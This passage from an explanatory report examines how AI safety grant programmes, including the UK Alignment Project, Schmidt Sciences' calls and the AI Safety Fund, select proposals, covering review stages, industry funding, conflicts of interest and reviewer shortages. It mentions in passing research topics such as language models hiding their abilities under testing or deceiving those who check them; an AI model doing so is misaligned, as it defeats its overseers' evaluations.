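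The ban also does not affect the first stage. Sponsors had not yet coached anyone in September, but they could still favour the kind of research they do themselves. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but conflict rules don't cover that kind of preference.

The UK AI Security Institute planned for a formal assessment panel to review the full applications and make recommendations, and for a "Selection Board Panel" to decide on funding. When it announced the results, it referred instead to expert reviewers and a moderation board, which are probably the same two layers under new names. The institute promised that the panel would be independent of the research sponsors, but this would still allow other institute staff to sit on it. It named the chair of the Systemic Safety Grants panel but does not appear to have named anyone on the Alignment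 Project panel.

### Where the cuts fell

The two schemes with published figures ended up almost equally selective. They got there by different routes.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlist | 82 (about 27% of applications) | 101 (about 13% of applications) |
| Awards | 20 (about 24% of the shortlist) | 60 (about 59% of the shortlist) |
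| Overall success rate | About 6.7% | About 7.5% |
| Who made the first cut | External reviewers | Research sponsors |
| Who assessed the shortlist | Panel with an outside chair | Expert reviewers and a board |

The percentages treat "over 300" as 300 and "over 800" as 800, so the true first-stage and overall rates are slightly lower.

In the Systemic Safety Grants, the external reviewers cut the number of applicants by a factor of 3.7, and the panel and the institute together cut it by a further factor of 4.1, so the two stages were about equally selective. In the Alignment Project, the sponsors' first cut reduced the number by a factor of 7.9 and the second cut by a factor of only 1.7, so an applicant who passed the first was more likely than not to win a grant. Of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants, about 700 had been rejected by mid-autumn, based on a short form.

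Outsiders had a say on every application to the Systemic Safety Grants, whereas the Alignment Project's final reviewers, whoever they were, saw about one in eight. The formal descriptions of the two schemes don't show this difference, because in both, experts outside the team that shaped the call assess a shortlist and an official body decides. The Alignment Project's approach used everyone's time efficiently if the sponsors judged well, but if they judged poorly, even a better panel could not have recovered the proposals they wrongly rejected, because it would never have seen them.

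Budgets largely determine how many applicants succeed at the last stage, so the 59 per cent does not show that the final panel was lenient. The first-phase budget for the Systemic Safety Grants was £4 million, which covers 20 grants at the £200,000 maximum. The institute was therefore going to fund about 20 projects whatever the panel thought of the other 62.

The Alignment Project's budget grew during the round, from over £15 million at the start to £27 million by the time the institute announced the awards. Spread over 60 projects, £27 million is an average of £450,000 each. At that average, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist. This estimate is rough, partly because it isn't clear whether the totals include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. But the late money could explain much of the gap between the two schemes'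 second-stage rates, and the harsher first cut and the coaching could explain the rest.

The short first stage saved applicants a great deal of work. Suppose that a full Alignment Project application took 120 hours, NSF's estimate for its own proposals, and an expression of interest took 15. Then 800 short forms and 101 full applications would have taken about 24,000 hours, compared with 96,000 if everyone had written a full proposal. The saving depends on rejecting people early, with little evidence. A funder could estimate how many good applications it loses this way by letting a few dozen randomly chosen rejected applicants go through to the panel and counting how many the panel liked.

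The range of countries also narrowed, from 42 among the applications to eight among the winning projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This could have happened without a strong preference for a few countries. At a success rate of 7.5 per cent, a country that sent five applications of average quality would have had only about a one in three chance of winning anything. The number of applications from each country would settle the question, but the institute has not released it with the totals.

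### Funders with their own criteria

The Alignment Project gives its funders more power than NSF gave the two donors who watched its review. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder may score full applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the institute may set different terms for their grants.

Some of the funding came with conditions. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would give up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. Some funders would accept applications from companies.

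In the first version of its answers to applicants, the AI Security Institute recommended projects of four to six months. Two weeks later, it restricted that advice to projects it would fund directly and recommended 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. The two-year study of hidden abilities would have been far too long for the first recommendation but within the range of the second. The change mattered to universities, which can rarely recruit a researcher in time for a four-month project. One participant in the institute's webinar asked whether it was advisable to budget for new postdoctoral staff at all.

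With several funders choosing from one pool, there may not be a single cutoff rank for funding. A Canadian proposal that the panel ranked 70th could win a grant from money reserved for Canada, while a British one ranked 65th gets nothing. This mostly helps applicants, because a proposal that one funder finds dull gets a second chance with another, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The 60 awards may reflect the panel's judgement or the separate priorities of several funders. The institute hasn't said which funders, if any, used their own scores.

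### Money from the companies it tests

The funders include companies that build AI systems. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were in the coalition from the start, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The institute tests advanced AI models and says it has priority access to the leading ones. It therefore relies on companies for access to the products it tests, and now also distributes their money.

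OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money that came in by February. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* stated that the funding would pay for more of the projects that had already passed expert review, and that it did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process".

The order of events gives this claim some support. OpenAI's description implies that the reviewers had finished before its money arrived. If so, the money would have funded projects further down a list that other people had already ranked, adding about 12 grants at £450,000 per project. OpenAI would have had no say in the ranking, and applicants just above the original cutoff would have been funded anyway.

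But the statement comes from the party with an interest in making it, and the coalition's rules let any funder score applications its own way. When they announced the grant, neither OpenAI nor the institute said whether OpenAI had given up that right or which funder paid for which project. A ranked list of the shortlisted projects, with the funder of each, would let outsiders check the statement.

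A company could also influence selection without changing any scores. The institute may hesitate to support a research agenda that would embarrass a large donor, even if nobody asks it to hold back. This is of little concern under the Alignment Project's present scope, which covers methods of making AI safer that developers can use. It would be much harder for the institute to take companies' money and ignore their preferences if it ran a fund for independent audits of those companies' models.

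Capacity's *OpenAI Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reported related warnings from some people in the technology industry against relying too heavily on international technology giants, and quoted Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo. Amazon and Microsoft also sell cloud services, so Boost has a commercial reason to want them less involved, though that doesn't make the concern wrong.

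Advisers, as well as companies, are a possible source of conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. On the project's website, the AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing grants. Nothing published suggests that Bengio helped judge LawZero's application, but people who help set the research focus affect which proposals count as relevant. In a small field, distinguished advisers or their colleagues will often want to apply for grants, so it would help if the institute published how it handled such cases.

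### From the first round to the missing second

The institute's timetable put funding decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, and it announced the 60 awards three months later, in February 2026. The decisions may still have been made on schedule, with applicants told privately in November. Each host organisation then had to sign a funding agreement, in some cases with a different funder and on different terms. The government may also have timed the announcement to coincide with an international AI summit in India, which was closing when ministers made it. No published source gives the date on which applicants learned the outcome.

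The UK AI Security Institute and the government both said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still included this plan. By mid-August, the institute had posted the notice calling a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. It gave no reason, but said it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

The change matters most to the roughly 700 applicants who failed at the first stage. The institute had told them in advance that they would get no individual feedback but could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round. Applicants rejected for the Systemic Safety Grants or the Challenge Fund could still apply to the Alignment Project. As of August 2026, people rejected by the Alignment Project had no reviews to learn from and no date for reapplying.

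## Staff and outside reviewers at Schmidt Sciences and pooled funds

Schmidt Sciences, founded in 2024 by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. In 2026 it accepted proposals until 17 May for a programme called Science of Trustworthy AI, and researchers whom the Alignment Project had rejected could apply. Its own staff and external reviewers both judge proposals, and no published rule requires it to follow a vote or a ranking.

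Schmidt Sciences included one sentence in its call about who judges proposals, which would be "evaluated by Schmidt Sciences staff and external reviewers holistically". This could describe quite different procedures. Outsiders might read every proposal, with staff nearly always following their advice, or staff might reject most proposals alone and consult outsiders about a handful they already liked. Schmidt Sciences also hasn't said whether the reviewers ever meet, so this may not be panel review in the strict sense.

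Using both staff and outside specialists makes sense because staff know the budget, the funder's aims and the other applications, while a specialist is more likely to notice that an experiment can't work. But when the two groups disagree, nobody outside the process can tell whose view prevailed.

### An agenda with three aims

The call is based on Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. The agenda's first aim is to explain and predict misalignment, for instance by studying why a model that behaved well in training pursues a different goal once it has new tools or a longer task. The second is to develop better tests and remedies. A good test would measure the property it is meant to measure, predict how a model behaves in real use, and keep working after developers start training models to pass it. The third covers oversight of AI systems that outperform their human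 supervisors, and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

The university team that wants to know whether a language model can hide its abilities would fit the second aim well, because Schmidt Sciences wants to learn when models change their behaviour under testing. The team could ask for its full two years, since projects may last one to three. Its question wouldn't have to appear in the agenda, because Schmidt Sciences describes the listed questions as guidance and accepts others that serve the same scientific purpose.

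Schmidt Sciences says that experts from universities, industry and non-profits informed the agenda, but it does not name them. Some of them may also have reviewed proposals or applied for money, though nothing published suggests this or rules it out.

### Two tiers and six criteria

Applicants could ask for up to $1 million in Tier 1, or $1 million to $5 million or more in Tier 2. They could submit several proposals to either tier or both, whereas NSF's safety programme had allowed each researcher only one per deadline. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 projects, and gave priority in that tier to projects that would be the lead researcher's main work.

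Schmidt Sciences required the organisation receiving the money to be a non-profit or the equivalent, and capped indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, at 10 per cent. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, it also refused letters of support, which probably helped applicants without prominent contacts.

Staff and reviewers then considered six criteria:

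- **Research agenda fit:** whether the proposal engages with the intention behind the agenda's questions.
- **Scientific quality and rigour:** whether the work is technically sound and could produce findings that apply beyond the cases studied.
- **Potential impact:** whether success would materially advance the science, and whether there is a plausible argument that it would reduce risks from the most advanced AI.
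- **Feasibility and scope:** whether the project suits its budget and duration.
- **Team expertise:** whether the team has the skills, capacity and time.
- **Cost effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work.

The impact criterion covers how much harm the research would prevent, which none of the four added criteria in NSF's programme did. It also makes the reviewer's task harder, because a machine learning expert who can judge whether an experiment is sound may have no special skill in predicting whether its results will make AI less dangerous ten years from now.

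Both tiers used these criteria, with what Schmidt Sciences called a higher bar for Tier 2. It did not say how much higher.

### What holistic judgement allows and hides

Suppose reviewers mark each criterion out of ten and five is a pass. The hidden-abilities team gets 9 for fit, rigour, impact and expertise, 6 for cost, and 4 for feasibility because nobody knows whether its central experiment will work. A rival gets 6 on every criterion. Only the rival qualifies under the Alignment Project's rule that an application must pass every criterion. Reviewers who judge each application as a whole could prefer the team, whose average mark is 7.7 compared with the rival's 6.

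A fixed average would also allow that choice, but holistic judgement lets reviewers change the weight of a criterion from one proposal to the next. Doubtful feasibility is a serious flaw in a routine benchmark project, which has little to offer except reliable completion, but reviewers might forgive it in a cheap experiment that could overturn a common assumption. They can also consider how proposals fit together. Schmidt Sciences preferred collaborations between several laboratories and was considering grouping projects on the oversight of highly capable AI, and neither is easy to express as a score for a single proposal.

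This freedom makes the decision hard to check. An applicant can't tell how much a weak budget matters, or whether two reviewers who gave the same marks would draw the same conclusion from them. Schmidt Sciences could also turn down a proposal that every external reviewer rated highly without anyone outside finding out. NSF can overrule its reviewers too, but it sends applicants the reviews, so they can see when it has done so.

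Schmidt Sciences offset some of this by publishing four common reasons why proposals fail: they lack a core focus, they offer tests or tools without a credible argument that these measure what they should, their methods are vague, or they don't make clear what anyone would learn from success or failure. This list is more useful to applicants than most criteria. It also suggests that reviewers judge proposals less holistically than the term implies, since a proposal with vague methods may well fail whatever its other merits.

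Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, with later years depending on progress. This may make it easier for the funder to take risks, since a bad choice of three-year project may lose it one year's funding rather than three. But the team bears more of the risk, because it has to recruit people without being sure it can pay them in later years. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance if a university has to secure the money before it hires.

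### Awards before and after the 2026 call

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (February 2025) announced the programme's first 27 projects, which cost about $370,000 each on average. A single Tier 2 award of $5 million would equal half of that round's funding, so a selection mistake could now cost far more.

The announcement does not explain how Schmidt Sciences chose the winners. It also omits the number of applications, so the success rate cannot be compared with those of the British schemes. The winners included people with very different views of AI, such as Yoshua Bengio, who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of inflated claims about AI. This is slight evidence against the suspicion that the selection favoured one school of thought, but two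 grants are too few to show much about the other 25 projects.

Another winner, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the board of OpenAI, which was giving the programme's researchers access to its models. He also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, as Schmidt Sciences noted when it announced its support for that fund. Nothing indicates that these ties affected his grant, but Schmidt Sciences published no rule for handling them when it announced the awards.

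Schmidt Sciences used a more conventional process for its next call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), which invited proposals on models that use extra computing power to reason before they answer. Researchers first sent an expression of interest of up to 500 words, naming the most critical safety problem or opportunity that such models had created and explaining how they would tackle it. Schmidt Sciences then planned to invite some of them to submit full proposals for up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months. The 2025 criteria included novelty and the applicant's track record. The 2026 criteria mention neither by name, which may have slightly helped newcomers and researchers repeating important experiments.

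The results of the 2025 call are hard to trace. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* lists winners by name and programme, and recipients have published some details themselves. For example, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports that Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 from the programme's 2025 awards to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour. The sum and subject would fit the 2025 call, but the notice doesn't mention the call.

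Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on the 2026 call by summer. As of early October, it did not appear to have announced any awards or the number of applications, though it may have told applicants privately. It also invited proposals in 2026 for a separate pilot programme on detecting deception inside AI models, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

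### A joint call on many interacting AI agents

Schmidt Sciences also managed *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research that it funded with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The call invited research on what could go wrong when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) belonging to different people or companies deal with one another. Applicants had until 8 August 2026 to request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious work.

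The partners copied much of the wording of the Trustworthy AI criteria, including the promise to evaluate proposals holistically. They replaced the phrase about staff and external reviewers with a statement that the parties supporting the call would consider the applications. External reviewers may still have taken part, but applicants had no way of knowing.

They also loosened the impact requirement. A proposal could qualify by either advancing relevant scientific understanding or improving the ability to control risks, whereas the Trustworthy AI programme looked for both scientific progress and a plausible route to lower risk. A theorist with a result about bargaining between agents would probably find the joint call easier to satisfy.

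One of the eight criteria, "philanthropic fit", has no equivalent in the Trustworthy AI call. Reviewers had to consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives made companies unlikely to solve the problem. This criterion is easier to check than the British Challenge Fund's preference for projects that needed its money, because it concerns the problem rather than the applicant's finances.

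The last criterion let each funder apply considerations of its own. The partners didn't say what these were, or how they would settle a disagreement over a proposal. They may have agreed on most questions in advance, because Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation had each produced one of the three papers that inspired the call. Companies could not lead projects, but an AI developer could help decide which risks of AI agents deserved study. The partners planned to announce their decisions in autumn 2026.

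### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has relied on money from AI developers since October 2023. Its contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

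For its first round, in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Open calls followed late that year. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for research on AI and cyber-attacks offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and its *RFP* (2024) for research on AI agents offered up to $500,000. Both calls limited projects to one year, so the university team could not have entered its two-year study in either.

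Unnamed "grant evaluators" applied eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. "Peer review" here meant the applicant's own plan for getting feedback from other researchers during the project. The *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) from Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety projects, uses the same term for an initial check of scope and eligibility. Funders use the term loosely, so applicants may need to check what a particular fund means by it.

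In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $450,000 each. The Forum reported that they came from over 100 proposals, a success rate below 11 per cent, through "a rigorous review process", which it did not describe. The announcement came more than ten months after the January deadlines for the cyber and agent calls, but the winners must have known earlier because they already had their money.

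The fund's independence is the main concern, because it pays researchers to evaluate the kind of products that its donors sell. The fund stated in its calls for proposals that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, was running the fund at the time. The institute's launch notice, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, had also described a plan to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. The promise and the plan are compatible if company staff explained their models and stayed out of the selection, but neither the fund nor the institute appears to have published what limits it set on their role.

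Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Four of the fund's donors founded the Forum, which now manages grants for evaluating models like theirs. If Meridian had already chosen the 11 winners, the change didn't affect their selection. The Forum could settle this by publishing the date of the decision. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles, but hasn't said who will choose them.

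### What the funders disclose

The table covers the published calls, announcements and answers to applicants' questions. A funder with no policy listed may still have one in its private instructions to reviewers.

| | Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Multi-agent call, 2026 | AI Safety Fund, open calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Six, published | Eight, published | Eight, published |
| Who reviews | Staff and external reviewers | "Parties jointly supporting" the call | "Grant evaluators" |
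| Reviewers' names | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Number of reviewers | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Scores or weights | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Feedback to applicants | No commitment published | No commitment published | No commitment published |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None published | None published | Calls link to a policy that applicants must satisfy |
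| Number of applications | Not published | Not published | Over 100 |
| Winners | None announced by early October | Decisions due in autumn | Named, with project titles |

The AI Safety Fund discloses the most, partly because its round is over. It may also have had written rules for reviewers. The page footers of its cybersecurity call show the title of a different document, a May 2024 draft of terms of reference that seems to be about technical review. The fund doesn't appear to have published that draft.

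Funders have a fair reason to keep reviewers' names secret, because in a small field a reviewer may later need a job or a favour from someone whose proposal they criticised. NSF also removes reviewers' names from its reviews. But funders could publish the number of reviewers per proposal, the number of applications and the rules on conflicts of interest without identifying anybody. Foresight Institute, for example, tells applicants that at least three technical advisers will assess each proposal that passes its first check, and that it will also interview the applicant for 15 minutes.

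Secrecy about who the reviewers are matters more when the same donor supports several funds. Schmidt Sciences has contributed to all three funds in the table and to the Alignment Project. A researcher who is rejected by one fund and applies to another may get a new reviewer or, without knowing it, the same one. A second review can also help applicants. The AI Safety Fund told applicants that, with their permission, it might pass strong proposals to other philanthropists.

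## Finding qualified reviewers in a young field

A funder that promises external review needs people who understand the proposals, have time to read them and don't stand to gain from the outcome. AI safety has few such people, which affects who judges a proposal and how harshly.

### Why reviewers are scarce

By one rough estimate, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. This suggests that at least roughly half had been in the field for three years or less. Some brought long experience of machine learning or mathematics, but few can have seen many safety projects through from proposal to result.

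Suppose a programme officer needs someone to review a university team's proposal to study whether a language model can hide its abilities. The researcher who knows most about the subject works for the company whose model the team would test. Another specialist has applied to the same call, a third supervised the team's leader, and a fourth wrote a paper with the leader last year. A statistician in another department has none of these conflicts but has never tested a language model.

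Conflicts of interest are hardest to handle when reviewers work for AI developers, which employ many of the field's specialists. A developer may have a stake in a project because it makes the product being studied, helps fund the call for proposals, or both. But company staff also know how the most advanced models are trained and tested, which most academics can't observe directly, and a funder that excludes them all loses that knowledge.

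Reviewing also takes specialists away from research. In Italy's national academic promotion system, serving on a two-year selection committee reduced evaluators' output by about 20 per cent of a typical year's publications. Reading eight grant proposals takes much less time than serving on such a committee, but the same few specialists may get review requests from several funders, journals and conferences.

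Funders can't easily make up for the shortage of reviewers by relying on staff. In March 2026, a former grantmaker estimated, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The grantmaker had also seen Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough to fund, mostly because it had too few people to evaluate them.

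### How many reviewers a call needs

If a call attracts 300 proposals and the funder wants three reviews of each, it needs 900 reviews, which takes 113 reviewers if each reads eight proposals. These figures are assumptions, but the result is not far from practice. The UK's Systemic Safety Grants used more than 150 external reviewers for a little over 300 applications.

Conflicts of interest can increase the number of reviewers needed, depending on how specialised the reviewers are. If each reviewer could judge 50 of the 300 proposals, and conflicts ruled out a fifth of those, 40 would remain and the funder would still need about 113 reviewers. If each reviewer can judge only eight, each conflict means one fewer review. The table assumes this narrower case, with conflicts spread evenly among reviewers.

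| Share of suitable pairings lost to conflicts | Proposals each reviewer can still read, on average | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 113 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 141 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 188 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 282 |

The supply of qualified reviewers may be much smaller. Suppose that a third of the 600 technical researchers, or 200 people, have enough experience to review. If half of them are on teams that applied to the call, 100 remain. If a quarter of those work for companies the funder excludes, 75 remain. If half of those agree to help, the funder gets about 38 reviewers. They could write about 300 reviews, or one per proposal instead of three.

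Each step in that calculation is a guess, and a funder that recruits from ordinary computer science departments has far more people to ask. If the Alignment Project had wanted three external reviews of every expression of interest, its 800 applications would have required 300 reviewers on the same terms, equal to half the technical field. It would have had to recruit from those departments. The number of reviewers needed may be one reason it left the first cut to its research sponsors.

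Micah Cheatham, NSF's chief management officer, told the National Science Board in February 2026 that the agency had difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and rapidly developing technologies, Cobb reported. AI safety fits both descriptions. NSF planned to start by revising its conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers. Its new minimum of two reviews also helps, since it would reduce the number of reviewers needed in the example from 113 to 75.

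FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that also makes grants, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. In *Grantmaking*, an undated page on its website, it attributes this restriction to "limited evaluation capacity" and says it planned to launch open calls soon. Its stated obstacle was a shortage of people to judge proposals rather than of money, since the programme had $12 million from Open Philanthropy.

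With nomination, experts do much of their judging before anyone writes a proposal. This saves everyone time, but a capable mathematician whom no nominator knows has no way to apply. Nominators are also likely to know their own students and collaborators best, and normal conflict rules would stop them from reviewing those people's proposals.

### Near and distant experts

When the closest specialists have conflicts of interest or no time, a funder has to ask people whose work is further from the topic. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how this distance affects scores. They ran a competition at an American medical school for short proposals on hormone-related disease, and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge 150 proposals. Some evaluators had published on the disease, some had only worked with people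 who had, and some had no link to it.

Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was judging them. The researchers collected 2,130 scores. To measure how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own work, they compared its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

In an experiment that randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was 0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on the statistical method. Because of the random assignment, the closest evaluators can't simply have received worse proposals. The experiment's designers think specialists notice more of a proposal's faults, while its potential benefits are plain to everyone.

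A safety proposal can gain an advantage when none of its reviewers understands it well. If three close specialists read one proposal and three outsiders read another of equal quality, the second might average nearly a point higher on a ten-point scale. A funder could reduce this unfairness by giving each proposal the same mix of reviewers, such as one close specialist and two people from neighbouring fields. When specialists are scarce, spreading them evenly probably matters more than finding a perfect match for a few proposals.

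Boudreau and colleagues also found that scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. This result is less certain than the one on distance, because they could not assign novelty at random or rule out that very novel ideas turn out worse on average.

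Experts whose field was close to the proposal's were harsher in the medical school experiment, but on real NIH committees they seem to have helped applicants whose work was related to their own. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The method and figures that follow come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which covered almost 100,000 applications.

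Li treated an applicant and a reviewer as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Permanent committee members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applicants at the same meeting who were related to the same number of members but to different numbers of permanent ones. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

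To separate knowledge from favouritism, she needed to measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. NIH applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, so she matched applications to papers that the same person published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the citations. Committees were better at telling strong applicants from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the same area. If committees had ignored that connection, losing both the bias and the knowledge, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. The published paper cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

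The two studies may differ in large part because the medical school's evaluators didn't know whose ideas they were scoring, while NIH's reviewers did. NIH's reviewers also discussed the applications with one another. Specialists may judge an anonymous idea more harshly than one from a colleague whose work they respect. AI safety funders usually want to know about the team, so their reviews are probably closer to NIH's. But citations may be a poor measure of what these funders want, because a safety paper can attract many citations without making any AI system safer.

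### When reviewers doubt the premise

Reviewers from neighbouring disciplines also struggle to judge a proposal when its value depends on a disputed account of AI risk. The hidden-abilities project, for example, matters most if future models might deceive the people checking them, and a statistician has no special insight into how likely that is.

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, observe that scoring a proposal partly means estimating how likely it is to succeed and how valuable success would be. They add that in fields with competing schools of thought, the score may depend substantially on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's beliefs. Two reviewers could agree completely about a team's method and still score its proposal very differently.

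The choice of reviewer pool can largely determine a project's score. Suppose that reviewers who take AI risk seriously would give a project 9 out of 10, and those who think the risk is far-fetched would give it 3. The expected average is 7.2 if 70 per cent of the available reviewers take the risk seriously, but 4.8 if only 30 per cent do. Adding more reviewers from the same pool makes the average more stable but doesn't bring it any closer to the truth about AI risk.

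People often enter AI safety because they find the risk convincing, so a panel of safety specialists isn't neutral either. Li quotes an NIH reviewer, a neurotoxicology specialist, who admitted to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". A sceptical outsider may be right to object when a proposal assumes a danger without arguing for it.

A funder can at least ask outside reviewers two separate questions, whether they think the concern behind a project is justified and how much the project would teach us if it were. The funder could decide for itself which risks it wants to study and state this in the call. It would still have to decide what to do with a project that scores 9 on one question and 3 on the other, but it would know what the reviewers disagree about, which a single score of 6 would hide.

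### Looser conflict rules

NSF's plan to start with its conflict rules is a sensible response to the shortage of reviewers. In the table above, reducing the share of lost pairings from 40 to 20 per cent saves 47 reviewers without the funder recruiting anyone new.

Li's findings give some support to this approach. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 per cent. So a funder that bars everyone with an intellectual connection to an applicant may end up with slightly worse projects as well as fewer reviewers.

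But Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant, which is a much weaker tie than sharing a laboratory, a grant or an employer, so her results are little help in deciding whether an applicant's business partner or former supervisor should be allowed to review. The safest rules to relax are probably those that treat every co-author alike, since two of the fifty people listed on a company's technical report may never have spoken to each other.

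The company researcher could answer factual questions without voting, as a research sponsor can at the UK institute. The officer would have to tell the other reviewers where the answers came from, so that they could give less weight to any that favored the company.

Looser rules may disadvantage newcomers most. Li told the association that reviewers' preference for their own subfields could make the profession look "clubby" and discourage people from entering it. This matters in AI safety because the UK institute and others are trying to attract researchers from different fields. An economist applying for the first time would be at a disadvantage against applicants whose work the panel's reviewers already admire.

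### Paying and training reviewers

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments on working peer review systems, most of them at journals. Two tested payment. The *Journal of Public Economics* offered some referees a $100 gift card for reporting within four weeks. About 72 per cent of them accepted the invitation, compared with 64 per cent of those given the same deadline but no money, and the typical report arrived about eight days sooner.

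*Critical Care Medicine* offered reviewers $250 for each completed review, regardless of when they submitted it. Half of the journal's invitations led to a review when the offer was open, compared with 42 per cent when it was not. The editors saw no difference in the quality of the reviews. The journal alternated between paying and not paying every two weeks instead of assigning individual reviewers at random, so other differences between those periods might explain part of the increase.

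At those rates, a funder that needs 113 people would have to send about 227 invitations with payment, or 268 without it. Paying $250 for each of the 900 reviews would cost $225,000, a small part of a $10 million call. Payment is probably worthwhile, although reading eight proposals is more work than reading one paper, and $250 may not persuade a well-paid engineer at an AI company. If the field has only 75 suitable people, however, the funder will still be 38 reviewers short even if it pays.

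Setting a shorter deadline is even cheaper. When the economics journal cut its deadline from six weeks to four without offering money, the median report arrived 12 days earlier, and the number of people who agreed to review did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Training has a much worse record. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave some new reviewers an experienced mentor for their first three reviews. Over four years, the mentored reviewers' reviews scored about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for reviewers without a mentor. A workshop at the *BMJ* made reviewers more confident but not measurably better. These experiments were often small and mostly taught people how to review, not a new subject. A two-hour briefing on how researchers test language models might still help an experienced statistician, who lacks that specific knowledge but already has the judgement that training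 seems unable to supply.

A funder could also give a scarce specialist a narrower task. Three medical journals used a volunteer register to invite librarians who were experts in literature searches to check review articles. Some articles needed eight or more invitations before anyone agreed, but about four in five of the articles chosen for this check got one. These articles were 13.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected at the first decision, which Boudreau takes as evidence that the extra expertise influenced editors. AI safety funders could share a similar register and ask a specialist in testing models to assess only the testing part of a proposal while others judge the rest.

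### Applicants reviewing one another

Funders can also require applicants to review each other's proposals. In the imaginary call, each of the 300 teams would review three other proposals, producing the necessary 900 reviews without outside experts. Of the remedies here, only this one automatically adds reviewers as applications increase.

Applicants who review one another are rivals and could give low scores to improve their own chances. They would gain little from this in a large call, where getting all three of their assigned proposals rejected would remove only 1 per cent of the competition. The temptation is much stronger in a call with 12 applicants, or where the funder plans to make one award per subject and sends each team its closest competitors' proposals. A funder could split the applicants into two groups with separate budgets and have each group review the other's proposals,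 so that reviewers' scores don't affect their own chances.

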